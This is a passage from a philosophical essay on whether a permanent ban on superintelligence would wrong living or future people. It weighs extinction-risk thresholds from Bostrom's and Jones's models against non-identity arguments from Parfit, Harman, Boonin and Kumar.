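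These figures are averages, and the acceptable risk depends on how many years a person has left. At a 3% discount rate and with no change in quality of life, someone who expects to live another 60 years should accept a risk of up to 34%, and someone who expects to live another five should accept up to 87%. The old and the sick have fewer years to lose and less time to wait for the risk to fall. The same is true of many poor people, because people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, despite being younger.

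Bostrom concludes that giving priority to the worse off would favor an earlier launch. This seems right if age and illness make people worse off in the relevant sense. But a young person who dies in a failed launch at 20 fares very badly too. Someone who thinks those who die young are the worst off could give priority to protecting her instead.

### What economic models find

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that an economics journal published in 2024, had already calculated how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. A planner adds up the discounted welfare of everyone alive at each future date. If *U*₀ is this total without advanced AI and *U*₁ is the total with it, assuming that everyone survives, then the planner should use the AI as long as the risk is below

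δ\* = 1 − *U*₀/*U*₁

In the main comparison, AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. In a second version, it also cuts the yearly risk of death from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The results depend on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

| γ | Threshold if AI only speeds up growth | Threshold if AI also halves mortality |
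|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When γ is above 1, consumption can improve a life only up to a limit. At γ = 3, even infinite consumption would justify an extinction risk of only 2.6%. The model sets no such limit on the value of longer lives, which Jones describes as "in the same units" as extinction risk. An American today might reasonably refuse to take a 5% risk of death for a fortune but accept it for another century of health.

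These thresholds are much lower than Bostrom's 97%, mainly because of different assumptions about how much longer superintelligence would let people live and how much weight their later years receive. With similar assumptions, the models mostly give similar results. If the yearly risk of death falls from 1% to 0.5% and the discount rate is 1%, Bostrom's formula gives a threshold of 25%, close to the 26.5% and 29% in the table.

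Jones's total includes people born later, so it is not a purely narrow person-affecting measure of the loss to the living. Including them can raise or lower the threshold. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, a much lower discount rate reduces the threshold from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI only makes people richer, because there is more future to lose. If AI also halves mortality, the lower rate raises the threshold from about 30% to 91%, because all the later generations would gain longer lives too.

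Houlden's *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (2024) extended the model to include pauses for safety work. After a programming error was corrected in August 2025, the results showed that a pause was best in some cases. The baseline in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) assumes that AI would raise growth to 30% a year and uses a 3% discount rate. On those assumptions, the planner should develop the technology only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28%. Someone who expects superintelligence to bring mainly wealth should therefore be far more cautious than someone who expects it to end ageing.

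The case against a ban depends more on the medical forecast than on the economic one. Nobody has shown that superintelligence could keep a 90-year-old's risk of death as low as a 20-year-old's. Medical optimists find this plausible, but calculating thresholds cannot confirm it.

### Does delay kill people?

Defenders of rapid development often measure the harm of delay in deaths. Barnett writes that a ten-year delay would mean the deaths of nearly a billion people whom faster medical progress might have saved. This figure is probably too high. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people die in ten years, and new treatments would not save all of them. Testing treatments and getting them to billions of people takes time. Still, even a tenth as many deaths would be a catastrophe by any ordinary standard.

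Delay can also save living people by reducing the risk that everyone dies. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, a one-year delay would save as many lives as it lost, on average, if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one. Both judgments fit this calculation, which counts only people already alive. His disagreement with supporters of a pause is therefore largely about how much a delay would reduce the risk.

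Whether a ban would *kill* the people who die waiting for a cure is a separate question. Disease would kill them, and people do not usually say that a scientist who retires early kills the patients she might have cured. But a ban stops others from developing a cure, which is more like locking a gate so that an ambulance cannot get through. Locking the gate can harm the patient, but it can also be right if the ambulance's only route crosses a crowded playground. Supporters of a ban should therefore count these deaths against it, but the deaths do not show that a ban would be wrong.

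### Objections to the arithmetic

The formula would also justify a massacre. Suppose someone could give 3% of people 1,400 more years each by killing the other 97%. This would pass the test because people would get an average of 42 more years, compared with 40 if everyone were left alone. Bostrom notes that *x* could stand for the expected fraction of people whom a launch kills. Almost everyone would find the deal monstrous. For anyone who cares about humanity's survival, a 97% chance that everyone dies is even worse, because the survivors of the massacre could have children and rebuild.

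One reply is that the formula only identifies when a gamble raises life expectancy. That is correct, so meeting the formula's threshold is not enough to make a risk acceptable. Another reply is that killing people on purpose differs from allowing a risky technology to go ahead, even if the expected deaths are the same. A third is that the massacre would divide people into winners and victims, whereas everyone shares the same fate in the gamble. These two replies show that the cases differ, but not that the gamble is acceptable. Jones mentions a similar limitation. His planner treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population, and many people would be more cautious about extinction.

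**Living people care about more than their own lives.** Bostrom considers their concern for others, but only for others who are alive now. A grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want an earlier one for hers, and he thinks such wishes roughly cancel out. Wishes about humanity's survival do not. Suppose, with an invented figure, that someone values humanity's continuing after her death as much as 10,000 years of her own life, and that humanity would survive without superintelligence. She should then prefer an immediate launch to a permanent ban only if the risk is below about 12%. A narrow view can include this concern because she is a living person and the launch could frustrate her own preference.

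It is unclear how many people care this much. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, guesses that the average person would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He cites no survey, and people's answers might change if a dying parent's cure depended on taking the risk. But if he is even roughly right, Bostrom's model leaves out much of what living people want.

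**Life extension might come without superintelligence.** Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments from weaker AI or ordinary medicine would justify much longer delays. He thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that age-related decline would soon slow by 90%, since most people now alive would live to see the launch. He models such a change but does not estimate how likely it is, which is a serious gap when comparing launching with never launching.

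The effect of permitted technology depends on the discount rate. If it gave people 100 more years of life instead of 40, the threshold for acceptable risk would fall only from 97% to 93% without discounting, but from 44% to 23% at a 3% discount rate. If permitted technology could eventually hold the risk of death as low as superintelligence could, longer life would give people no reason to accept the danger, though they might still want superintelligence for other benefits.

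On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond that age makes nobody much better off. This view would remove most of the benefit of a 1,400-year life. It would also make launching superintelligence look especially dangerous for the young, who have not yet had their 70 years.

His reply is that people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study shows that many very old people want another year, but it can't show that anyone would want another thousand years. Someone might reasonably reject the 70-year limit and still think later centuries of life would be worth much less than the first.

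Häggström calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause". He fears that policymakers will take the results as support for rushing ahead, while Bostrom can answer that he was only exploring one moral view. The criticism is partly fair. Bostrom states the restriction clearly in both his subtitle and his text, but he also writes without qualification that surgery is the appropriate analogy, which is true only if the interests of existing people settle the matter.

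The analogy also lacks the patient's consent, which ordinary surgery requires. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He does not demand that everyone agree, since that would amount to a total prohibition. A permanent ban would also bind people who had not agreed to it, including patients who would gladly take the risk. But unlike someone choosing an operation, they could not take it alone, because a launch that might save them might also kill everyone else.

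## Would a ban wrong future people if the same people were born either way?

Suppose human reproduction worked differently, so that the woman who dies of cancer in 2227 would have been born with or without the ban. If superintelligence would have been safe, the ban harmed her, because she would have lived longer without the ban. Parfit does the same when he discusses Depletion, imagining away the non-identity problem to see what objection would remain. If even people born either way would have little complaint against a ban, it matters much less that real future people would owe their existence to one.

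The two centuries between the ban and her death do not weaken her complaint, just as a century's delay before anyone is cut does not excuse someone who leaves broken glass in a wood. One might also doubt that future people can have rights at all. On the will theory, a person has a right only if they can demand or waive its enforcement, and people in 2227 cannot do either to people in 2027. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* contrasts this with the interest theory, on which rights protect a person's interests. People in 2227 will have interests, and choices made now can damage them, so the rights they will have then can limit what people may do now. On this theory the woman could have a complaint, but whether she does depends on what earlier people owed her.

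### Greater and Lesser Depletion

Depletion comes in two versions. Under Greater Depletion, the people who inherit the depleted world live about as well as the depleting community does over its first century, and worse than some generations before and after them. Under Lesser Depletion, they live much better than people do today, but still much less well than conservation would have made possible.

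Parfit thinks that rights may provide some objection to Greater Depletion. Nobody has a right to a share of a particular resource. If a community uses one up but invents technology that gives its successors the same opportunities, they have nothing to complain about. But people may have a right to opportunities, or a quality of life, equal to those of other generations, and Greater Depletion gives them less. (In the real world they could never have had more, which raises the separate problem of rights that nobody could have fulfilled.)

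Parfit denies that rights provide any objection to Lesser Depletion. He believes that, on any plausible theory, people who are already much better off than we are have no right to be better off still. If the same people would exist either way, the community would be denying them very large benefits for the sake of small ones for itself and its children. Parfit does not think this unjust, since the losers are better off than the gainers. The objection comes instead from beneficence, the part of morality concerned with doing good to others. Anyone who called the choice a violation of rights would have to agree with the 18th-century philosopher William Godwin, who thought that everyone has a right to whatever a utilitarian would give them. Most people who believe in rights, however, think of them as limits on the pursuit of the greatest total benefit. An objection from beneficence is only a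 reason against the choice, and may not be enough to make it wrong.

If medicine and permitted AI keep improving, life under a ban resembles Lesser Depletion. On the invented figures used earlier, people would live 110 years on average, compared with 85 with no further progress in AI and 150 with superintelligence. If progress stopped, they would live about as well as people do now, as in Greater Depletion. A ban on AI research is more likely to cause stagnation than one that spares existing systems. Conditions could also get worse. Bostrom says a pause could bring recession, a more bitter struggle over limited resources, and longer exposure to dangers that more advanced AI could have reduced.

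But a ban differs from Greater Depletion even if progress stops. The people who deplete a resource enjoy it, and their successors go without. Under a permanent ban, nobody gets superintelligence. Those who impose it also give up the cures, though they benefit by avoiding a launch that might kill them. The woman who dies in 2227 therefore cannot complain that earlier generations kept something for themselves and left her without it. She could complain of unequal treatment if the ban were temporary, for example if a government lifted it in 2250 and everyone born later lived to 150.

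### What does one generation owe the next?

Meyer and Roser (2009), in *Enough for the Future*, argue that justice between generations is mainly a matter of ensuring that people have enough. One way to define "enough" is by basic needs, such as food, without which anyone would suffer serious damage. By this standard, people who live to 110 in reasonable comfort would have no complaint, but many people would have one if progress stopped. Pogge (2023), in *Pharmaceutical Patents and Economic Inequality*, reports that over three billion people today, 42% of humanity, cannot afford a healthy diet. However, they probably do not need superintelligence, since the world already has the means to feed them.

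Making sure that others have enough cannot be all that people owe one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on justice between generations gives the example of a thief who takes a new convertible from a rich man's garage. The owner still has far more than enough, but the thief has clearly harmed him. Nobody owns an uninvented cure the way he owned the car, but the example still shows that a well-off person can have a complaint.

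A second standard is that each generation should leave the next no worse off than it was itself. A ban meets this standard even if progress stops, as long as conditions don't get worse. One objection is that people today also inherited a scientific tradition that keeps raising living standards, and the freedom to continue it, so by imposing a ban they would pass on less than they received. But earlier generations also closed off some kinds of research, such as experiments on unwilling patients, and few people think this cheated their descendants.

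John Rawls's principle of just savings requires each generation to save whatever its successors need to establish and maintain just institutions. Once those institutions are secure, a generation only has to pass on at least the equivalent of what it received. Courts, schools and fair elections need funding, but they do not require the much longer lives that superintelligence might make possible, so a ban probably satisfies the principle unless conditions get worse.

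Rawls's method for choosing the principle is less favorable to a ban than the principle itself. He imagines people who do not know which generation they belong to, and asks what rate of saving they would want all earlier generations to have followed. People who might live in 2227 would surely want their predecessors to have developed cures, but they might instead belong to the generation that a failed launch of superintelligence kills. Rawls was writing about savings, and his method gives no clear answer about a dangerous technology without an estimate of how dangerous it is.

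The most demanding standard requires present people to give future people the best they can. Utilitarianism sets roughly this standard, since it counts the interests of present and future people equally and aims to satisfy them all as far as possible. As De-Shalit (1998) points out in *Future generations, obligations to*, this may be very demanding. Almost any sacrifice today could help someone in a long line of later generations. This objection is weaker than usual here, because permitting superintelligence would require people to accept danger rather than to save or consume less.

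The table applies the four standards to people living under a ban, assuming that superintelligence would have been safe.

| Standard | Progress continues | Progress stops | Conditions get worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for a decent life | Met, if the gains reach the poor | Not met for the very poor | Not met for even more people |
| No less than the previous generation had | Met | Met | Not met |
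| Rawls's just savings | Met | Met where just institutions are secure | Probably not met |
| The best that people can provide | Not met | Not met | Not met |

So if ordinary progress continues, only the most demanding standard gives later people a complaint. This agrees with Parfit's view of Lesser Depletion. But all four standards concern only how much later people have, not how they came to have less than they could have had.

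Suppose a world government had permanently banned vaccines in 1800, and that the same people would have been born either way. In 1950, a woman loses her son to smallpox. She is much better off than people were in 1800, and her society has just institutions. Even so, telling her that the people of 1800 merely failed to be generous seems badly inadequate. She was not asking them for anything, since other people would have made the vaccine if the ban had not stopped them.

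### Failing to help and stopping others from helping

Imagine a disease that kills 1,000 children a year. A health ministry rejects an application to fund research into a cure and spends the money on malaria nets instead. The parents of the sick children may think it chose badly, but the ministry can't fund everything. Now suppose a charity offers to pay for the research and the ministry makes the research a crime. If the research would have succeeded, the same children die in both cases. But the ministry can no longer defend itself by saying it needed the money for something else, and it has to explain why it stopped people who were willing to help.

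Patents on medicines are a real example. In 2013 the company Gilead introduced sofosbuvir, a drug for hepatitis C, at $84,000 per course in the United States, roughly 3,000 times its production cost. Five years later, only about 7% of the 71 million people with the disease had received treatment. Other manufacturers could have sold the drug for far less, but patent law prevented them in many countries. Pogge concludes that governments that enforce such laws are "arguably violating the patients' human rights" when patients suffer or die as a result.

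A ban on superintelligence differs because the cures do not yet exist. Gilead's competitors could make a known drug, whereas nobody can be sure what superintelligence would discover. A ban prevents a rescue only if the rescue would otherwise have happened, so the complaint against a ban is less certain, but it does not disappear. If a cure would very probably have come, a government cannot excuse itself by saying it banned the research early.

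Philosophers discuss this kind of interference using what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* calls safety net cases. In one, a man jumps from a burning building and a firefighter puts a net beneath him. The man's enemy pulls the net away, and the man dies. Most people would say the enemy killed him. In another case, a man learns that his accountant has misunderstood him and is about to give 10% of the man's income to save lives in a remote village. He phones to stop the payment. He also acts to remove help, but he seems only to be letting people die.

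Jeff McMahan explains the difference partly by who provided the aid. He thinks someone who withdraws aid merely allows harm only if he provided that aid himself and it either needs more from him or has not yet started to work. Matthew Hanser instead treats these cases as a separate category, as do Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland. Hanser thinks preventing a rescue is normally no worse than letting someone die, but is worse if the means of rescue belong to someone else. Barry and Øverland think people should sacrifice more to avoid removing a barrier to harm than to avoid merely allowing harm, but less than to avoid doing harm.

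A government that bans superintelligence would be stopping other people's work, not withdrawing its own help. On each of these views, that gives the woman who dies in 2227 a stronger complaint than if the government had only declined to fund the research. Samuel Rickless disagrees because he thinks removing a barrier to an existing threat only allows harm. In his view, people misjudge the burning building case because the enemy is malicious. When a firefighter moves the net from under one falling person to catch five others, he seems to have let the one die. Supporters of a ban could say they are in the firefighter's position.

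They could also question whether the developers were entitled to offer this rescue. Timothy Hall argues that when someone denies another person a resource, it matters greatly who has a right to that resource. Suppose research into the childhood disease might release a virus that kills everyone. The researchers own their laboratory but not the lives they would be risking, so forbidding their work is unlike pulling away a net that somebody had a right to put there. However, this reply depends on the size of the risk, since driving to work also puts strangers in some danger.

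### Can anyone have a claim to a gamble?

If the research had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8.3 billion people, expected deaths would be 8,300. The disease kills that many children in a little over eight years, so the parents would have good reason to resent a permanent ban. If the chance were one in ten, expected deaths would be 830 million. The disease would take 830,000 years to kill that many, so hardly anyone would think a ban wronged the parents.

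Applying this to the woman who dies in 2227 takes some care, because a launch that killed everyone in 2030 would prevent her from ever being born. To keep the supposition that she exists either way, imagine that the catastrophe, if it came, would come when she was 40. She lives to 80 under the ban and would live to 150 if superintelligence went well. With a 20% risk of catastrophe, her life expectancy without the ban is 128 years:

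0.8 × 150 + 0.2 × 40 = 128

So the ban lowers her life expectancy by 48 years, not 70. With these invented figures, the gamble raises her life expectancy as long as the risk is below about 64%.

If the gamble affected only her, as a pill with the same odds would, a government would need a very good reason to forbid it. But a launch would also expose her neighbor, who might rationally prefer a certain 80 years to a gamble with a 20% chance of dying at 40. Häggström's complaint is as personal as that of a patient waiting for a cure. He is 58 and writes that Amodei has more influence than almost anyone else on whether he will survive to 65.

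Most people who distinguish killing from letting die would give the neighbor's claim more weight. If the launch fails, the developers will have killed him, whereas the ban only prevents her from being saved. But his claim does not let him veto every risk. If the danger were one in a billion and the cures were nearly certain, it would be very hard to justify refusing them to everyone for his sake. A claim to a gamble therefore makes sense, but only if the other people exposed to the gamble could reasonably be expected to accept it.

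Whether a ban wrongs future people also depends on what people knew when they imposed it. A doctor who withholds a drug because good evidence suggests it is deadly does not wrong the patient, even if the drug would have cured her. Similarly, a ban could leave the woman with 70 fewer years of life without wronging her, if her predecessors had good reason to fear a catastrophe.

A boy who dies of leukemia at nine has a much stronger complaint against the ban than a woman who dies at 80. On the "fair innings" view, which Bostrom mentions, someone who dies before a normal lifespan has missed a fair share of life. That share would grow if people normally lived to 500, but under a ban it does not grow that far. So the woman has had roughly her share, while the boy has lost nearly all of his. The years he lost were not a luxury, and it would not comfort his parents that his generation was richer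 than the people of 2027.

His case also shows a weakness in comparing whole generations. The average person under a ban may be much better off than people today, as in Lesser Depletion, but a child who dies at nine is worse off than almost anyone who reads about him. If justice requires that each person have enough, not just each generation on average, he may have a complaint of justice even if progress continues.

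Supporters of a ban can reply that no society can promise to cure every disease. It owes the boy a serious effort with the means it can safely use, and a ban on superintelligence alone leaves scientists free to make that effort. The seriousness of dying at nine also counts against a launch, because a failed launch would kill nine-year-olds too. A 1% risk of killing everyone alive today amounts to 83 million expected deaths, many of them children's.

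This reply is convincing while the danger lasts, but a permanent ban would continue even if the danger passed. The debate over medical patents is similar. Patents keep some patients from getting medicines, but they also reward companies for developing new ones. Pogge answers that governments could reward companies according to how much their medicines improve health, and let other manufacturers sell the medicines cheaply from the start. If that would work, excluding poor patients is unnecessary. Similarly, if a conditional ban would protect people just as well as a permanent one, a child who dies after superintelligence could have been made safe has a complaint that cannot be answered by citing the original danger. Defenders of a permanent ban would have to show that later governments could not be trusted to judge when it was safe to lift a ban. They might be right, since companies that stood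 to make trillions from lifting it would have a strong incentive to say it was safe.

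## Can a choice wrong people who would not exist without it?

The woman who dies of cancer in 2227 would never have existed without the ban, so she cannot say that it took away 70 years she would otherwise have lived. She has a complaint only if a choice can harm or wrong someone without leaving that person worse off.

Gregory Kavka's 1982 example of the slave child makes it easy to believe that a choice can wrong people who would not exist without it. As *The Nonidentity Problem* recounts it, a couple sign a binding contract with a wealthy man to conceive a child and hand it over at birth to be his slave, in return for $50,000. The child suffers but has a life worth living, and without the contract the couple would have had a different child or none. Kavka called their conduct "outrageous", and hardly anyone disagrees.

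So the fact that a child would otherwise never have existed does not seem to excuse everything people do to it. But the ban took away a cure for cancer, a disease people had long before anyone thought of superintelligence, and did not enslave anyone. An account can therefore be right about why the slave child is wronged and still give little support to the claim that the ban wrongs the woman.

### Harm without being made worse off

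Suppose someone drops a gold bar from the sky as a gift, and it hits you on the head. The gold more than makes up for the injury. Seana Shiffrin, who used a case like this in 1999, thinks the donor has still harmed you. She counts broken limbs, disability, pain and death as harms, whatever else a person gains along with them. She contrasts harms with pure benefits, goods such as extra wealth, pleasure or nonessential knowledge that neither remove nor prevent a harm. A rescuer may break someone's arm to save their life, because this prevents a greater harm. It is much harder to justify harming someone to give them a pure benefit.

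Of the benefits forgone under a ban, a cure for the woman's cancer would have removed a harm, whereas doubling her income would have been a pure benefit. Extra years of life are harder to classify. Death is on Shiffrin's list of harms, but someone who lives to 150 still dies, so superintelligence would only have postponed that harm.

In *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, Harman (2004) holds that an action harms a person if it causes them pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity, even if they would not have existed otherwise. She measures harm against life in a healthy body with a normal human lifespan, not against the life the person would otherwise have had.

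Harman's standard is what is normal for a healthy member of the species. Cancer falls short of it at any age, but dying at 80 does not, since 80 is roughly a normal lifespan today. Superintelligence might have made 150 normal if governments had allowed it, but a technology that nobody built does not change the standard. On her account, the woman's illness is a harm, but the loss of another 70 years probably isn't. The boy who dies of leukemia at nine suffers both an illness and an early death.

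The action must also cause the harm. In Harman's main example, a government adopts a lax policy on radioactive waste because the existing rules are inconvenient. The policy changes who is later born, and the pollution gives some of these people burns and fatal cancers. A ban on superintelligence would not make anyone ill in this way. It would stop other people from finding a cure, which may be worse than failing to help but is different from causing the disease.

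However, the ban might also cause her illness by causing her to exist. Harman describes a woman, Tammy, with a temporary condition that means any child she conceives now will be deaf. If Tammy waited two months, she would have a different child, who could hear. Hanser thinks a mother in this position is not responsible for her child's deafness, because she is not responsible for the condition. Harman thinks Tammy still harms the child, because conceiving now causes a deaf child to exist. By this reasoning, a ban harms the woman simply because it leads to the birth of someone who will get an incurable cancer, whether the ban causes the disease or withholds a cure.

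If causing someone to exist who will suffer counts as harming them, harm would be extremely common. Opening a railway line also changes who is born, and some of those people will get cancer. Harman accepts a similar result about parents, who on her view harm every child they create, since every child will suffer something. She thinks parents do nothing wrong as long as the harms are not too serious and they could not have created a child who would avoid those harms. So on her view, showing that an act harms someone does very little to settle whether it is wrong. She also asks whether people had an alternative with similar benefits and without similar harms.

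If superintelligence would have been safe, the ban had an alternative in which other people would have lived in the woman's place, with lives at least as good and without the cancer. There might have been fewer of them, but Harman denies that the benefits of extra lives can excuse serious harms. She does allow such harms when the alternative is tragic, such as human extinction. On her view, a serious risk that superintelligence would kill everyone could therefore justify the ban, even if the ban harmed the woman.

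Harman treats pure benefits differently. She considers a policy called Super-Conservation, which would slightly slow the rise in our own living standards and make future generations vastly better off, though they would live well without it. Parfit thinks we ought to adopt it, while Harman thinks doing so would be kind but not required. She says that poor children would likewise have no duty to give up their ice cream so that fifty rich adults could have daily massages for life. Most of the wealth and extra centuries of life that people hope for from superintelligence would be pure benefits. On her account, later people could therefore complain that a ban left them with cancer, but not that it kept them from living to 150.

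Boonin doubts that it gives them even that. His standard example is Wilma, who will have a blind child, Pebbles, if she conceives now. If she first takes a pill every day for two months, she will have a different child, Rocks, who can see. Molly Gardner argues that Wilma harms Pebbles, because Pebbles would be better off if she existed and could see. Boonin replies that, by the same test, parents harm a child by conceiving her without X-ray vision, immortality, or immunity to cancer.

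Harman's standard of normal health avoids some of these results, since no healthy human has X-ray vision. But Boonin's examples are a problem for anyone who wants to use such an account against a ban. They include immunity to cancer and freedom from ageing, which enthusiasts hope superintelligence will bring but no human has ever had.

Boonin also asks why this kind of harm should matter to Pebbles. She would have to tell Wilma, in effect, "You harmed me by doing the best for me that you possibly could." He sees no reason for Pebbles to resent this, or for Wilma to apologize or pay compensation.

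Harman answers that people can have a complaint about something they do not wish undone. She imagines a man whom the Nazis imprison in a concentration camp. What he learns there about life makes his life better overall than it would have been, and he would not give it up. The Nazis still wronged him. The example convincingly shows that people can wrong someone without leaving him worse off. But the man would still have existed if his captors had left him alone. They also did something terrible to him, whereas the lawmakers who imposed the ban did nothing to the woman's body. The example fits the slave child much better than it fits her.

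*Have We Solved the Non-Identity Problem?* argues that accounts like Harman's and Shiffrin's only partly solve the problem. On its view, polluters harm future people in a way that matters morally, but this gives us weaker reasons not to pollute than we intuitively think we have. Bradley (2012), in *Asymmetries in Benefiting, Harming and Creating*, finds it hard to defend any general asymmetry between harming and benefiting. Harman's account needs this asymmetry, because otherwise 80 good years would easily outweigh the woman's final illness.

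### Rights that a choice both creates and violates

James Woodward argued in 1986 that an act can violate someone's rights even if it leaves that person better off. In his example, an airline agent refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of Smith's race, and the plane then crashes, killing everyone on board. The agent has saved Smith's life but has still violated his right not to suffer racial discrimination. On this view, the couple in Kavka's example wrong the slave child because everyone has a right not to be a slave.

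Smith, though, existed before he reached the ticket counter. It is stranger to say that a choice violates the rights of someone it also brings into existence. *Wrongful Life* (Archard 2004) tries to explain how it could. It argues that I violate a child's right if I prevent her from enjoying what she has a right to, or if I knowingly and avoidably put her in a situation where she cannot enjoy it. One way to do the latter is to bring her into existence when I know she will never be able to enjoy it.

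It is harder to say which of the woman's rights a ban would violate. Woodward thinks future people have a right that others not knowingly pursue policies that will "kill, injure, or poison them", at least if there is no weighty justification and a policy without such risks is available. A ban does not poison anyone, and the closest it comes to violating a right is obstructing a rescue. Even if people have a right that nobody obstruct their rescue, a ban would not violate it under Woodward's conditions unless superintelligence was known to be safe, because launching it could also kill people. Harman objects that Woodward fits these rights to the verdicts he wants. For instance, Woodward denies that people have a right against an amputation that saves their life, but thinks they have a right against nuclear waste even if they would never have lived without it.

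Parfit's more general objection is that people who are glad to be alive can waive the right that was supposedly violated. He illustrates this with a letter to *The Times*. A British politician had welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, and a middle-aged man wrote in to say that his mother had been 14 when he was born. His early years had been hard for them both, but his life was now well worth living, and he was outraged by the suggestion that it would have been better if he had never been born. Parfit agrees with the politician, but he does not think the mother violated her son's rights, because the son could waive any right he had to a better start in life. In the same way, someone who proposes marriage and is glad to be accepted waives his right to privacy towards the person he marries.

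The woman might also waive any right that the ban violated, since she might be glad to have lived even in the last months of her illness. But Parfit admits that not everyone would react like the man who wrote the letter, so an appeal to rights might still support some objection to Greater Depletion, though not to Lesser Depletion.

David Velleman denies that being glad to be alive waives anything, and he seems right. A woman who met her husband in the hospital after a drunk driver hit her may be glad, on the whole, that the accident happened without having forgiven the driver. Parfit's defenders can answer that a surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who needs the operation to survive, since the patient would agree if he could. But the surgeon acts for the patient's sake. The couple who sell their child into slavery do not act for the child's sake, and the child could reasonably refuse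 to excuse them.

Appealing to rights can also commit us to condemning parents who seem blameless. Imagine a couple who are slaves themselves and cannot escape, so that any child they have will be a slave. If the first couple violate their child's right simply by bringing it into existence as a slave, so do these parents, but hardly anyone would blame them. Under a ban, every couple who have a baby in 2200 bring it into a world without the cure. If that violated the baby's rights, all of those parents would be guilty. So if anyone is at fault, it must be the people who closed off the cure, not the parents.

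One could say instead that the first couple *exploit* their child, because they sell its freedom for money. The enslaved couple gain nothing from their child's slavery, so they exploit nobody. This explains the difference between the couples well, but it hardly applies to a ban. The people who impose a ban do not profit from the woman's cancer. They want to be safe from a dangerous technology, and they give up its cures along with everyone else.

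Robert Noggle argues instead that the wrong lies in making it impossible to meet one's own obligations. Wilma will owe her child, Pebbles, protection from blindness, and by conceiving now she ensures that she cannot provide it. A government might similarly owe its citizens treatment that its own ban has put out of reach. Boonin, following David Wasserman, replies that Wilma could never have protected Pebbles from blindness, so her choice did not make this impossible. That reply works less well for a government. Giving Pebbles sight was impossible in itself, whereas the woman's cancer could have been cured, though she was unlikely to exist in a world with the cure. Roberts tries to use this difference between unlikely and impossible in the argument from probability.

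### Duties to whoever comes to exist

A driver speeds past a parent who is teaching a child to ride a bicycle. Nobody is hurt, but the driver has wronged them both by putting them at risk. In *Risking Future Generations*, Kumar (2018) starts from this case and argues that people can wrong future generations in much the same way, even if their choice determines who will exist.

Kumar's argument relies on T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that we should act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To test a principle, we consider how it would affect people in different situations, which Kumar calls standpoints. We need to know only what people in each situation typically have reason to want, such as safety from injury, and not who they are. A motorist can see that pedestrians would object to drunk driving without knowing their names. Likewise, people deciding whether to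 bury nuclear waste only have to consider what anyone living near it centuries later would have reason to want. If they choose recklessly, they wrong the people who eventually occupy that standpoint.

The relevant standpoint for a ban is that of someone in the 23rd century with a cancer that superintelligence could have cured. Anyone in that position would have a strong reason to reject a principle that let lawmakers permanently prohibit a safe source of cures. Kumar says that whether a choice wrongs a person does not depend on whether it harms her. His account therefore does not require showing that the ban caused the cancer, and it can cover forgone benefits more easily than Harman's.

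But superintelligence may not be safe, and people exposed to a launch could object too. Kumar discounts each objection by how likely the bad outcome is. With the invented figures used earlier, the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and people live 80 years under the ban or 150 after a successful launch. Someone in 2227 can object that the ban denies her an 80% chance of 70 more years, or 56 years on average. Someone alive in 2030 with 40 years left can object that a launch gives him a 20% chance of losing them, or 8 years on average. If only years mattered, the objection to the ban would be stronger until the risk reached about 64%.

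But a contractualist need not simply count years. A young man may have more reason to object to being killed by other people's gamble than an old woman has to object to missing her second century. More strangely, the test leaves out two considerations that matter a great deal when the danger is extinction. It compares objections one person at a time, so it makes no direct difference that a failed launch would kill 8.3 billion people instead of one. Kumar also excludes any interest in coming to exist, so the possibility that nobody would be alive in 2227 doesn't count against a launch.

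Kumar answers Parfit's point about waiving rights. In Kumar's view, whether the lawmakers treated later people with respect depends on what the lawmakers could expect in 2027, when they knew those people only under a general description. The woman can therefore blame them for their indifference to "people in 2227" even though, looking back on her own life, she is glad they passed the ban.

Boonin thinks Kumar confuses two meanings of a phrase like "people in 2227". It can mean the particular people who turn out to live then, as when someone says that Wilma's child, whoever it is, will have a right to an American passport. But the lawmakers could not have done better for those people, who would otherwise never have existed. The phrase can also mean the position that one set of people or another will fill. An unfilled position has no feelings or interests, so it can't have rights. Kumar might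 combine the two meanings and say that the woman has a right concerning how lawmakers treat whoever fills the position. Boonin finds this contrived. If Sue reads one stranger's emails but not those of Bob, another stranger, she does not violate Bob's rights.

The combined version is less odd in politics than in private life. A citizen can object to a rigged court even if the rigging favored her, but her objection is to the court, and it would be strange for her to ask for damages. Kumar's account gives the woman in 2227 similar standing to object. It explains how lawmakers could fail to take people like her seriously, but not how they made her worse off.

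Caspar Hare tries to supply that missing comparison. In his 2007 example, which Boonin retells, Tess is an official in charge of car safety. Her new regulations make injuries less severe but also change how people drive, so different people have accidents. Because of the regulations, Jill breaks a finger when she would otherwise have been unhurt, and Jack avoids breaking his back. The regulations are bad for Jill but better for "accident victims", whoever they turn out to be, and Hare thinks Tess's duty is to accident victims in this general sense. Similarly, Wilma's choice is worse for "her child", and a ban could be worse for "future people", even if it is worse for no particular one of them.

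Boonin has two objections. He thinks Tess's duty is to minimize injuries, not to make accident victims as well off as possible, since otherwise she could do her duty by steering accidents towards people who were healthier to begin with. He also thinks she has this duty only because she agreed to it when she took the job, whereas Wilma never agreed to anything similar. Without a limit like this, a doctor opening a new practice ought to choose healthy patients, because "her patients" would then be better off.

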